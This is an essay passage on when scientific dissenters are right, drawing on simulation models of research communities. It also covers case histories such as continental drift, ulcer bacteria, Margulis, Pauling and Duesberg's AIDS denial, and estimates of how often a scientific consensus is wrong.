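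Much of the difference came from mistakes in the program. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the code and found that a follower would move to a visited square that was merely as good as its own. On flat ground, a follower took one step, moved back to the square it had just left, and then went back and forth between the two forever. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. With the rules working as intended, the results for groups of ten were quite different:

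| Rule | Found both hilltops, 2009 | Average steps, 2009 | Found both hilltops, corrected | Average steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | none succeeded | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

Alexander and colleagues also counted followers' and mavericks' discoveries separately in mixed groups. A hundred followers alone explored 23% of the significant squares, and when 50 mavericks joined them, the followers explored 21%. The mavericks made discoveries of their own but did not make the followers more productive. In groups of 100, searchers who steered away from their nearest neighbours found both hilltops in a median of 37 steps, compared with 54 for mavericks. These searchers all followed the same rule, so the group did well without differences in temperament.

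Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, kept the landscape but changed how the scientists behave. She thought it implausible that followers would repeat work they could read. The economist John Hicks, for example, built on John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* without writing it again. In her model, "extractors" choose an unvisited square close to someone else's best discovery, and "explorers" choose one as far as possible from where others have been. She also varied how far scientists could see and move.

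When scientists could see and move only one square, groups made up only of explorers did best. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total significance, and a half-and-half group had found 8%. When scientists could see and move three squares or more, mixed groups did best. Their advantage increased with distance up to ten squares, the largest limited range that Thoma tried. Extractors can benefit from explorers only if they hear about the explorers' discoveries and are flexible enough to follow them up. At a range of ten, the average extractor discovered more than four times as much as the average explorer, so a scientist who wanted only to make discoveries would choose to be an extractor. Thoma suggested that fame and research grants may persuade some people to explore anyway.

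Her model supports the idea that a group needs different kinds of researcher better than the 2009 model does. In both models, though, every visit to a square reveals its true value, so nobody can publish a wrong result that others then accept. Alexander and colleagues noted that if scientists sometimes measured a square wrongly, mavericks might miss a hilltop for a very long time, because they avoid squares that someone has already explored. Thoma similarly noted that repeating other people's work is useless in her model but helps to detect mistakes in real science. Finding an error that others have accepted means going back to a question that everyone considers settled, which a patient specialist who repeats old experiments might do but an explorer who always seeks new ground will not.

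### Slow communication and stubbornness

Zollman (2007) modelled a community of scientists who can mislead one another. Each scientist repeatedly uses whichever of two methods currently looks better, then revises their opinion based on their own results and those their colleagues report. Suppose the usual treatment works for 75% of patients and a rival works for 80%, but doctors believe the rival works for only 25%. They prescribe the usual treatment, which works as often as they expect, so they learn nothing about the rival. Checking one another's records would not help, because none of the records covers the rival.

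A few unlucky early trials can convince a scientific community that the better of two methods is the worse one. In Zollman's simulations, communities were more likely to settle on the better method if their members knew less about one another's results. A misleading result that everyone hears about may lead them all to abandon the better method at once. If scientists hear only from a couple of colleagues, some of them keep using it long enough to find out that it is better. But communities that share less take longer to agree on the right answer.

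In 1954, a widely read study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients reported that no bacteria lived in the human stomach. The study used a stain that barely shows the bacterium responsible for most ulcers, and for about two decades few researchers looked further.

Zollman later made some of the simulated scientists stubborn by giving them strong initial beliefs that took a lot of evidence to change. Stubbornness kept well-connected communities from being misled by unlucky early results, and communities of very stubborn scientists did best when everyone could see all the results. But when stubborn scientists also heard from few colleagues, disagreement lasted too long, and many communities had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

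Scientists in Thoma's model need to see more of one another's work, while those in Zollman's do better when they see less. The models differ because reports in Thoma's are always true, whereas reports in Zollman's may come from an unlucky trial. Real fields contain both kinds of report, so neither model can be used to determine how much scientists in a field should share.

*In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, examines how far Zollman's result depends on his choice of numbers. They found that poor communication helps when the problem is hard, for instance because the two methods are almost equally good and the scientists have little data. In easier conditions the advantage disappears, but the delay remains. They argued against telling scientists to communicate less, since a community usually can't tell which situation it is in. The benefit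 of temporary disagreement depended less on the choice of numbers. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2023), Wu and O'Connor warned that the mechanisms that create such disagreement can also harmfully delay agreement on a successful theory. In medicine, patients would keep receiving the worse treatment during the delay.

### Ruling thinkers in

Readers face a similar choice when they decide whose ideas deserve their time. In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), Scott Alexander imagined a box that produces new scientific hypotheses, half of them false and half as important as relativity. He argued that the box would be the most valuable object in the world, and might still be if only one hypothesis in a hundred were true, because scientists could test them all and discard the failures. He thought original thinkers resemble the box. Newton noticed patterns that others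 had missed, but he also saw patterns in the Bible that were not there. Later physicists used his theory of gravity without studying his Bible codes.

Alexander recommended judging thinkers by their best ideas, so that one excellent idea is reason enough to read someone who also has many foolish ones. He cautioned that if 99 of someone's ideas are stupid, that is evidence that the hundredth has a flaw you haven't noticed, and that a beginner should read a textbook instead. But he thought that too many people choose their reading as though they were recommending it to the public.

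His argument assumes that testing a hypothesis takes little money and time. A reader of the essay pointed out that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost €7.5 billion, and that checking some of one scholar's work had taken tens of hours, even in an area close to the reader's own speciality. If every hypothesis from the box needed its own collider and one in a hundred were true, finding each true one would cost about €750 billion.

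The tests must also be accurate. If only one hypothesis in a thousand is true, a test that wrongly accepts 5% of the false ones will pass about 50 false hypotheses for every true one. Judging an argument by whether it sounds convincing is probably a much less accurate test, because a clever thinker's false ideas can sound convincing too.

Other readers compared the people who take on such work with angel investors, who put their own money into new companies and expect most of them to fail. A few people with time and expertise could examine a wide range of odd ideas and pass on the best, while everyone else waited. This is Kitcher's division of labour applied to reading. It works only if these people are good at telling strong ideas from weak ones and if others do not take their interest in an idea as a sign that it is true.

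Anna Salamon, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, had once used Alexander's argument herself. When people complained to her about a particular thinker's obviously bad arguments, she encouraged them to keep listening to him. In a February 2019 comment on the essay, she wrote that she regretted this for two reasons.

The first was that a community needs to vet its members. Physicists build on what all the thinkers in good standing accept instead of re-examining everything they know each morning, and this works only if people can lose their good standing by reasoning badly. The second was that even a reader who wants only fresh ideas can meet someone who lies or manipulates, and this can disrupt the reader's thinking for a long time. An individual is unlikely to detect every manipulative tactic, so members of a group should warn one another. Salamon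 still thought that unreliable people could be valuable sources of hypotheses, and that a group should not exclude honest people for being wrong.

Alexander mostly agreed. He replied that he had been thinking of books and should have included more warnings about meeting people in person, where charisma is more powerful and people's judgement is worse. He also admitted that advice to be open to eccentric geniuses will reach gullible readers, who cannot tell that they are gullible. He still thought the advice did more good than harm. He worried less about believing something false forever than about missing an important idea.

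Salamon later reversed much of her position. In November 2020, she wrote that she would no longer make the same comment, and in August 2021 she apologised for her part in the thinker's exclusion. He had intensely criticised her and many others in the community, and she now believed this had influenced her without her admitting it. She still thought people should be protected from manipulation, but by giving them more information rather than by discouraging them from talking to anyone.

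Her two points hold whether or not she was right about this person. Groups need some way to decide whose conclusions to build on, and false ideas can do more harm than wasting readers' time. But her apology shows how vetting can go wrong. The members who decide that someone reasons too badly to deserve a hearing may be the people that person criticises, and if they share an error, they are unlikely to judge the criticism well.

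### When dissent does harm

A dissenter can also damage inquiry by making other people's work harder. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that some attacks on climate science had forced researchers to answer a flood of needless objections. The attacks had also made some scientists afraid to study certain topics or to state their conclusions as firmly as the evidence allowed. This fear may also cause errors, since researchers who all understate a danger for the same reason will not correct one another.

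Biddle and Leuschner proposed that dissent from a claim harms the pursuit of knowledge if it meets four conditions together:

- Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks the accepted standards of its field.
- The dissenters go to great lengths to avoid unnecessary costs to producers, such as the makers of a product, and in doing so accept more danger to the public.
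- The costs to producers and the dangers to the public fall mostly on different people.

A manufacturer might dispute evidence that its chemical disrupts human hormones, and test the chemical on a breed of rat that hardly reacts to hormones. If the manufacturer is wrong, the public will become ill while the company keeps its profits, so the dissent meets all four conditions. An astronomer's eccentric theory of distant galaxies fails the first condition, however poor the theory is.

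Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann disagreed with this approach in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). They doubted that such tests could reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent, partly because people disagree about which consequences are severe and how much risk is acceptable. They also feared that discrediting or silencing dissenters would discourage legitimate criticism and increase public distrust. They thought the main task was to give the public good reasons to trust scientists.

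The second condition is especially hard to reconcile with the shared-error argument, because if a field's error lies in its own standards, anyone who corrects it must break them. The other conditions reduce the risk of classing such a critic as harmful, since a critic with nothing to sell will seldom meet all four. But they also exclude some harmful dissent. Margulis's denial that HIV causes AIDS was dangerous, yet it does not meet the conditions because it protected no manufacturer.

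## Case histories of vindicated and failed dissenters

Margulis was right about mitochondria and wrong about HIV. To find out whether other dissenters have similarly mixed records, one can compare what they claimed, their standing in the field, how hard and how long other scientists resisted, what settled the matter, and what else they believed.

### Alfred Wegener and continental drift

In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same fossil plants and reptiles occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists explained the fossils by proposing land bridges that had later sunk. Wegener answered that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a land bridge could not simply sink into it.

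Alfred Wegener had a doctorate in astronomy and worked as a meteorologist and polar explorer, so geologists could fairly call him an outsider. Most of the speakers at a 1926 meeting of petroleum geologists in New York rejected his theory of continental drift. His supporters in the field included du Toit, whose stubbornness Kitcher admired, and the British geologist Arthur Holmes, who suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the continents might carry them along.

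Wegener thought that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also believed that Greenland was moving west by many metres a year, several hundred times the real rate of about two centimetres. Geologists were right to reject his mechanism and his speed, but they were wrong to conclude that the continents don't move.

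Wegener died on the Greenland ice in 1930. Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full* gives the delay in accepting continental drift as four decades, but many American geologists rejected it until the late 1960s, more than fifty years after his first paper. They changed their minds because of data that nobody could have collected in his lifetime. Instruments towed behind ships detected magnetic stripes in the sea floor, in matching patterns on either side of the mid-ocean ridges. The stripes showed that new sea floor forms at the ridges and moves outward.

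Wegener's other unusual opinions have also held up well. He argued that the Moon's craters came from impacts when most astronomers thought they were volcanic, and he supported the theory that changes in the Earth's orbit set the timing of the ice ages.

### Barry Marshall and Robin Warren on ulcers

*Publish or perish*, an essay in a scholarly journal, tells the popular version of the ulcer story. A young doctor with no research experience notices that antibiotics cure ulcers and proposes that bacteria cause them. He has to swallow the bacteria himself because "Nobody believed" him and his colleague Warren.

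Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in stomach samples in 1979. Marshall was a trainee there, and the hospital encouraged trainees to take on a research project. Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005) write in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* that Marshall's boss sent him to Warren in 1981. The hospital's gastroenterologists supplied samples, and its microbiologists tried to grow the bacteria. So both men were insiders, though Marshall was a beginner and thought this had helped him. "If the dogma is incorrect, it's better to know nothing about it", he said.

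*Helicobacter pylori* grows slowly, and laboratory staff threw out the first 34 cultures after two days. They left the 35th for longer over Easter 1982, and colonies appeared. In a study of 100 patients, Marshall and Warren found the bacteria in all 13 with duodenal ulcers and in 80% of those with gastric ulcers.

Marshall and Warren did meet resistance. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down a summary of their study for its annual conference, and the editor of *The Lancet* had trouble finding reviewers who agreed that the full paper was important. He published it anyway in June 1984, five months after they submitted it. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, found that the reaction depended on the specialty. Microbiologists at a 1983 workshop in Brussels were excited, and several went home and looked for the bacteria in their own patients. Gastroenterologists, who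 had long believed that acid caused ulcers, were much less receptive.

The gastroenterologists had evidence for their belief. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, plausibility and Greek tragedy* notes that drugs that neutralised or suppressed acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs and healed again when they resumed. Thagard judged that the evidence for the bacterial theory was meagre in the mid-1980s, since finding bacteria alongside ulcers doesn't show that they cause them. He reported that even gastroenterologists who were very interested in the idea disliked hearing it pushed at conferences before anyone had done the experiments.

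In 1984, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria he suspected of causing ulcers. He developed severe gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but took antibiotics before an ulcer could form, so the experiment didn't settle the question. A trial he and his colleagues ran from 1985 to 1987 was much better evidence. They gave 100 ulcer patients different combinations of drugs, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew whose bacteria had gone. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients who no longer had the bacteria and in 61% of those who still did.

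By then many others were working on the problem. A medical writer quoted in *Vindicated "Crank" Scientists of the Modern Age*, an online discussion, counted the papers on it in the main medical database and found nearly exponential growth after 1983. By 1987 groups in Africa, China, Peru and the Soviet Union had found the bacteria in patients with gastritis. Thagard noted that some researchers who tried to refute Marshall confirmed his results instead. In February 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel concluded that ulcer patients with the infection need antibiotics.

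Researchers took up the idea within about three years and agreed on treatment within ten. Ordinary doctors, many of whom don't read reports of trials, were slower, and in 1996 many still prescribed only antacids. A patient who saw several doctors could have concluded that the medical profession was ignoring Marshall. He and Warren were competent specialists, and neither became known for rejecting anything else that doctors believe.

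John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, better fits the popular story of the rejected dissenter. From 1958 he treated ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics, and he eventually claimed to have cured nearly all of some 30,000 patients. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. The next year he asked the Greek government to test his pill against the usual treatment on 100 patients, and it refused. The Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas in 1968. He died in 1980, two years before researchers in Perth cultured the ulcer bacterium.

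He was probably right, but his contemporaries had little evidence to judge by. He had never seen or grown the bacterium, his notes did not record how each patient fared, and he relied mainly on patients' testimony. Science-Based Medicine compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with an unorthodox regimen. Gonzalez also relied on testimonials, fought with regulators and pleaded for a proper trial, so nobody could have told from the two men's behaviour which of them was right. When researchers later compared Gonzalez's regimen with chemotherapy in patients with pancreatic cancer, those who chose his regimen lived for a median of about 4 months, and those who chose chemotherapy about 14.

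### Lynn Margulis on cells and on AIDS

In her 1967 paper, Margulis argued that free-living bacteria had given rise to mitochondria, to the chloroplasts where plants carry out photosynthesis, and to the whip-like tails that some cells use to swim. She was right about the first two. Biologists have found no good evidence for the third claim, which she defended for the rest of her life.

Margulis had a doctorate in genetics when she took up the question of where chloroplasts and mitochondria came from. Hans Ris, who taught her at Wisconsin, helped to discover in the early 1960s that chloroplasts contain DNA. This is easier to explain if they were once independent organisms. The Russian botanist Konstantin Mereschkowski had proposed a bacterial origin for chloroplasts in 1905, and the American anatomist Ivan Wallin did the same for mitochondria in the 1920s, but few biologists took either man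 seriously. Margulis revived the idea just as the means to test it were becoming available.

Lynn Margulis argued that mitochondria and chloroplasts descended from bacteria. Her critics thought both could have developed inside the cell from its own parts, in which case their genes should resemble those in the cell's nucleus. When researchers compared genetic sequences in the late 1970s, they found that the genes resembled those of bacteria. Within a few years most biologists accepted her view of both structures, ending ten to fifteen years of resistance. The National Academy of Sciences elected her in 1983.

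Her later record is much worse. Few evolutionary biologists accept her claim that mergers between organisms, rather than the gradual accumulation of mutations, produce most new species. In 2009 she helped publish a paper proposing that butterflies and caterpillars descend from different animals that interbred, and other biologists refuted it within months. She also suspected that the US government had staged the attacks of 11 September 2001.

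Lynn Margulis's view of AIDS was connected to her work on cells. Her habit of looking for bacterial partners had served her well in 1967, when she argued that mitochondria and chloroplasts descended from bacteria. She also thought that cells' swimming tails came from spirochetes, a corkscrew-shaped group of bacteria that includes the cause of syphilis, and she spent forty years looking for spirochetes that others had missed. In 2009 she and several colleagues suggested that much of what doctors call AIDS might actually be syphilis, though she had no training in treating or tracking epidemics.

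### Linus Pauling on bonds, vitamins and crystals

Pauling's great achievement hardly counts as dissent. In the 1930s he used the new quantum mechanics to explain how atoms share electrons in chemical bonds, and chemists quickly adopted his methods. There was a rival theory, but nobody ridiculed his except Soviet officials and chemists, who denounced part of it around 1951 as bourgeois philosophy. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954.

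Linus Pauling took up vitamin C in the late 1960s, when he was in his sixties and had no medical training. In a 1970 book he recommended doses many times the official allowance to prevent colds. Dozens of trials have since found that regular vitamin C does not stop most people from catching colds, though it makes their colds slightly shorter.

He then extended the claim to cancer. In 1976 he and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying patients who received vitamin C had lived more than four times as long as 1,000 similar patients who had not. But the comparison patients came from old hospital records rather than random assignment, so doctors may have classed them as untreatable at a later stage of their illness. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota ran two randomised trials, published in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit. Pauling objected that many patients in the first had already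 had chemotherapy, and that those in the second had stopped taking the vitamin too soon. His better argument was that Cameron had started his patients on intravenous infusions, which raise blood levels of the vitamin far more than pills do. Researchers are still running small trials of infusions, but the claim that large doses by mouth treat cancer has failed.

Linus Pauling was trained in the X-ray study of crystals, so he was an expert in the field when he disputed the existence of quasicrystals. In 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman found an alloy whose atoms were orderly but never repeated in a regular pattern, which was impossible according to textbooks. Pauling insisted that the alloy was several ordinary crystals grown together at angles, which was a sensible suggestion in 1985. By 1987 other laboratories had grown larger and better samples that ruled it out, and in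 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal. Pauling still rejected quasicrystals when he died in 1994. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in 2011.

In 1984 Shechtman was the contrarian, opposed by Pauling, who spoke for the consensus. Ten years later most experts had accepted Shechtman's view, and Pauling, who hadn't changed his mind, was the contrarian. Pauling had usually been right to think he understood crystals better than others did, which may have made him slow to notice when he didn't.

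Williamson (2026) writes in *The Nobel Prize-winning scientists who ruined their legacies by staying alive* that history is full of laureates who went on to promote quackery. More than 600 people have won Nobel Prizes in the sciences, so even thirty such laureates would be less than 5% of the total.

### Peter Duesberg on HIV

Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was very much an insider. In 1970 he helped find the first known cancer gene, in a chicken virus that, like HIV, is a retrovirus. He had tenure at 36, and the National Academy of Sciences elected him at 49.

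In 1987 Peter Duesberg published a paper arguing that retroviruses were mostly harmless. He later claimed that HIV did not cause AIDS, and blamed recreational drugs and the anti-HIV drugs themselves. In Africa, he attributed the disease to malnutrition and ordinary infections.

Scientists did not ignore Duesberg. *Nature* printed his criticisms for several years before its editor, John Maddox, complained in 1993 that he treated every unanswered question as proof and brushed aside evidence against his own theory. *Science* spent three months examining his claims in 1994 and found that few researchers thought them persuasive. Studies that followed people over time showed that HIV infection predicted who would develop AIDS, while drug use without HIV did not. According to *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, a modelling study of South Africa, by 2014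 the treatments he called toxic had cut yearly deaths from HIV by about 75% compared with what would have happened without them. Duesberg held to his theory and died in January 2026.

He also opposed the vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. His other main theory, that cancer starts with the wrong number of chromosomes rather than with mutations in particular genes, was better received. Most specialists think he went too far in dismissing the mutations, but many considered the role of chromosomes worth studying.

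His views on AIDS mattered most in South Africa, where about 5.5 million people had HIV. President Thabo Mbeki doubted that the virus caused the disease. Harvard University's *South African AIDS policy tied to 330,000 lives lost* (2008) reports that Mbeki's government restricted the use of donated nevirapine, a drug that protects babies from infection at birth, and for more than a year blocked an international grant for treatment in one province.

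In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage, Gruskin and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 330,000 lives were lost between 2000 and 2005 because South Africa treated fewer people than it reasonably could have. According to aidsmap, they assumed the country could have reached 5% of eligible patients in 2000, rising to 50% in 2005 as prices fell and foreign money arrived. Neighbouring Namibia reached 71% and Botswana 85%. They credited each patient with 6.7 extra years of life, their lowest estimate, for a total of 2.2 million years lost. They added 1.6 million years for 35,000 babies whom nevirapine would have protected, or about 46 years for each baby.

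The number depends heavily on the 50% assumption, but other methods give similar results. The economist Nicoli Nattrass, whose estimate is described by AIDSTruth, used the Western Cape for comparison because that province had defied national policy and supplied the drugs. She calculated that if the whole country had done the same, it would have avoided 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007. The modelling study of South Africa found that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths from 2000 to 2014, and that a fast and thorough programme would have prevented 2.20 million. That gap of 480,000 covers a longer period, is measured against a more demanding standard, and includes delays unrelated to doubts about HIV.

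It is harder to say how much of this Duesberg caused. In October 1999 Mbeki publicly called AZT, one of the main drugs, dangerous, a claim close to what Duesberg had been writing for years. In 2000 he put Duesberg on a 44-member panel on the cause of AIDS, and more than 5,000 scientists and doctors responded by signing a declaration that HIV was the cause. But Mbeki also listened to other deniers, and his government gave cost as a further reason for delay. In 2002 Mbeki asked the deniers to stop using his name, and the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide nevirapine. Public clinics began offering wider treatment only in 2004.

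The estimates measure the effect of the government's policy, and none isolates Duesberg's share of it. He did not make the policy, but he gave it a scientific respectability that an amateur could not have given it. If his writings accounted for a tenth of the delay, they contributed to about 33,000 early deaths.

### Checking a list of ridiculed geniuses

Wegener and Marshall appear on popular lists of scientists whose colleagues mocked them but later had to accept their ideas. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, a 2017 post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on one such list. The list was alphabetical, so he had not picked the weakest entries.

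| Scientist and idea | Who resisted, according to Alexander | How long | Fits the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svante Arrhenius, charged atoms in solutions | His thesis examiners, while leading chemists competed to work with him | Professor after about 10 years | No |
| Hannes Alfvén, electrified gas in space | Astronomers | About 30 years | Yes |
| John Logie Baird, television | Nobody he could identify | Under a year | No |
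| Robert Bakker, warm-blooded dinosaurs | Many palaeontologists, but not his own teachers | About 7 years | No |
| John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, the transistor | Their boss | Not stated | No |
| J Harlen Bretz, giant floods in Washington State | Geologists | Decades | Yes |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, collapsing stars | Mainly the astronomer Arthur Eddington | Fellow of the Royal Society after 9 years | Half |
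| Ernst Chladni, meteorites | Scholars who thought them a superstition | Under 10 years | Half |
| Francis Crick and James Watson, DNA | The head of their laboratory, for political reasons | Not stated | No |
| Christian Doppler, the Doppler effect | Nobody he could identify | Not stated | No |

Three of the ten cases fit, counting partial fits as half each. Alexander concluded that most of the other dissenters had faced only brief doubts, had kept their colleagues' respect for other work, or had belonged to a sizeable minority. He guessed that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty.

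These were quick judgements based partly on short online biographies, and at least one looks too harsh. The mathematician Josef Petzval attacked Doppler's principle before the Vienna Academy of Sciences in 1852, a year before Doppler died, so Doppler probably deserves half a point. Wegener, who waited longer than any of the ten, would have been among the last names on an alphabetical list. Still, Alexander's main finding agrees with the ulcer story. People who retell these stories tend to describe a few sceptical reviewers as if they were the whole profession.

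He had once shared such lists himself. He came to distrust them partly because he kept discovering that views he thought daring were common among specialists. For years he had believed that scientists were ignoring how often published results fail when others repeat the experiments. Then a poll in *Nature* found that 90% of researchers considered this a crisis and only 3% did not. He had explained this pattern in an earlier Slate Star Codex essay, *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*. New findings reach the specialists first, then other researchers, then the people who write guidelines, and finally journalists, doctors and the public. A writer who tells the public what specialists already think will therefore look like a rebel to everyone except the specialists, who will see him as reporting their views.

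### Who gets the credit

Hanson argues in *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose* that dissenters usually lose even when they are right. He describes two young researchers, one who chooses a standard view and one who chooses an odd view. The first gets better jobs and contacts. Twenty years later the odd view becomes respectable, and universities and funders want to move into the new area. They back the cautious researcher, who has more prestige and can explain the idea in familiar terms, and students, journals and reporters do the same. If the cautious researcher uses slightly different methods, people come to regard those methods as the real breakthrough.

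Hanson thought this had happened to some degree to several people, including the physicist David Deutsch, Hanson himself, and Alfred Russel Wallace, who thought of natural selection independently of Darwin. He suspected that most of the successful contrarians we hear about belonged to strong groups that were slightly out of favour and later exaggerated their early weakness.

In *On Deutsches, Shors, and Vaziranis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave David Deutsch full credit for defining a general quantum computer when almost nobody else was thinking about one. But the only concrete use Deutsch found for it was comparing two bits, with a method that worked half the time. Anyone who had seen only that would have grouped the idea with many other promising ones that had led nowhere. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani, who were conventional computer scientists, then found a problem that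 such a machine would solve dramatically faster. Dan Simon tried to prove that the advantage was an illusion and found strong evidence that it was real. Peter Shor built on Simon's work to show that a quantum computer could break a widely used code. Aaronson thought Deutsch and Shor both deserved their fame, and that popular accounts were least fair to the people whose work came between theirs.

He also compared some dissenters to companies that patent every obvious idea and wait for someone else to make one work. He said such people publish many speculations without data, then complain of theft when one succeeds. Hanson asked what grants or posts they actually get from this. He added that he had claimed only that contrarians' share of credit might be too small for the risks they take, not that they get none. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg pointed out that conventional researchers also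 take risks. Many do respectable work and still fail to get a post because so many others do similar work slightly better.

The cases in this section only partly support Hanson. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize, Margulis became the best-known biologist associated with her theory, and Wegener is far more famous than the geophysicists who proved that continents move. Wallin and Lykoudis, who had the right idea but lacked evidence that others could check, are obscure. As Aaronson's account of Deutsch suggests, credit tends to go to whoever makes an idea testable, and that person can be a contrarian too. But dissenters who were right and got no credit are unlikely to appear in a collection of well-known cases, so these examples would look much the same if Hanson were correct.

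Alexander thought that dissenters also damage their own reputations. He argued that the same temperament leads people to challenge a field both where it is wrong and where it is right, and that later generations remember the excesses. Margulis did go too far, but she kept the credit for her theory of the origin of mitochondria, and her excesses mostly came after sequencing had vindicated it.

### Were the successful dissenters outsiders?

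If only outsiders could notice a shared error, most of the dissenters who were right should have come from outside the field. Sorting the claims by whether each person was an insider or an outsider on that particular subject can test this.

| Claim | Standing on that subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Continents move (Wegener) | Outsider | Right |
| Antibiotics cure ulcers (Lykoudis) | Practising doctor, outsider to research | Probably right |
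| Bacteria cause most ulcers (Marshall and Warren) | Insiders | Right |
| Mitochondria were once bacteria (Margulis) | Insider | Right |
| HIV does not cause AIDS (Margulis) | Outsider | Wrong |
| Large doses of vitamin C treat cancer (Pauling) | Outsider | Wrong |
| Quasicrystals do not exist (Pauling) | Insider | Wrong |
| HIV does not cause AIDS (Duesberg) | Insider | Wrong |

The even split results from choosing famous cases, but the strong claim is still false, because trained insiders found two of the errors in the table. Even Wegener had a predecessor in the American geologist Frank Taylor, who published a theory of moving continents in 1910, two years before him.

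The cases better fit a more modest idea, that people from a neighbouring field have an advantage. Wegener's knowledge of climate helped him see that traces of ancient glaciers in hot countries needed explaining. Microbiologists accepted the bacterial theory of ulcers before gastroenterologists did, and Thagard thought their interest had forced the gastroenterologists to take it seriously. Alexander noticed the same pattern among contemporary dissenters whom he found reasonable. For instance, Irving Kirsch, who argued that antidepressants work less well than people believed, is a psychologist, not a psychiatrist. Such people know enough to follow the evidence but haven't built a career on the usual interpretation. However, Pauling, whose claims about vitamin C did not hold up, was also a distinguished scientist from a neighbouring field.

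Alexander also suggested that experts' reactions can separate promising dissenters, who bore them, from cranks, who infuriate them. He admitted that the rule was weak, since complete cranks bore astronomers too. It also fails for Wegener, whom American geologists attacked with some anger.

### The dissenters nobody remembers

Margulis and Pauling each made major discoveries and were badly wrong on other subjects, and Margulis's 1967 paper contains both a major insight and a serious error within twenty pages. A person's past success therefore doesn't guarantee that their next claim is right, nor does a foolish belief refute their earlier discovery.

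Case histories cannot show how often dissenters are right because they suffer from selection bias. Most failed dissenters convinced nobody and were forgotten. In Scientific American, the astrophysicist Avi Loeb argued that for every neglected idea that finally won, there must be others that were correct but were forgotten because they never found a champion. This nearly happened to Lykoudis's idea. If the Perth cultures had been thrown out that Easter like the 34 before them, he might still be considered a quack.

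Famous cases cannot show how often dissenters are right, however many are collected, unless we also know what share of successes and failures become famous. Suppose that 1,000 people each dissent once and 20 of them are right. Half of those 20 become famous, and so does one in 200 of the other 980, perhaps because they already had a Nobel Prize or because their error killed people. Readers will then know about 10 successes and 5 failures and may conclude that dissenters are usually right, although only 2% were. Readers would know about the same numbers of each if 200 of the 1,000 were right, a success rate of 20%, but only one in 20 of them was recognised and one in 160 of the 800 who were wrong became notorious.

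## How often the consensus turns out to be wrong

Researchers have tried to count how often the consensus is wrong. That rate limits how many correct objections dissenters can make. If 50 of the 1,000 claims that a field accepts are false, critics can be right about only those 50. This rate is q in the formula for a dissenter's chances.

People who agree that the consensus is wrong tend to disagree about what is true. Those who denied that HIV causes AIDS variously blamed recreational drugs, malnutrition and syphilis. If a consensus has a 10% chance of being false, five competing theories that contradict it and one another have a combined chance of at most 10%, or an average of at most 2% each, because no more than one of them can be true.

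### Theories that scientists abandoned

The philosopher Larry Laudan gave the most pessimistic estimate of q. In 1981 he published a list of about a dozen once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned. The list, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, includes the crystal spheres of medieval astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric (a fluid that chemists once thought was heat) and the ether, through which light waves supposedly travelled. Laudan wrote that for every highly successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen once-successful theories that do not.

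Lists like this are the basis of the pessimistic induction, the argument that most of today's successful theories are probably false because most successful theories of the past turned out to be false. Tolstoy expressed a similar idea before Laudan, predicting in 1893 that later generations would regard some of his century's science much as his own regarded medieval scholasticism.

Laudan never explained how he arrived at his ratio of six false theories in every seven accepted ones, and he chose his examples because they had failed. It also isn't clear how to count theories. Modern evolutionary theory could be one theory, or natural selection and genetic drift could each count separately. If the ratio were correct, a contrarian who rejected accepted theories at random would be right 86% of the time.

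Counting abandoned theories also misleads when most of them come from a few fields. Suppose nine of ten fields have kept the same main theory since 1850, and the tenth has replaced its theory 20 times. There are then 20 abandoned theories and only 10 surviving ones, but nine of the ten current theories belong to fields that have not abandoned a main theory since 1850.

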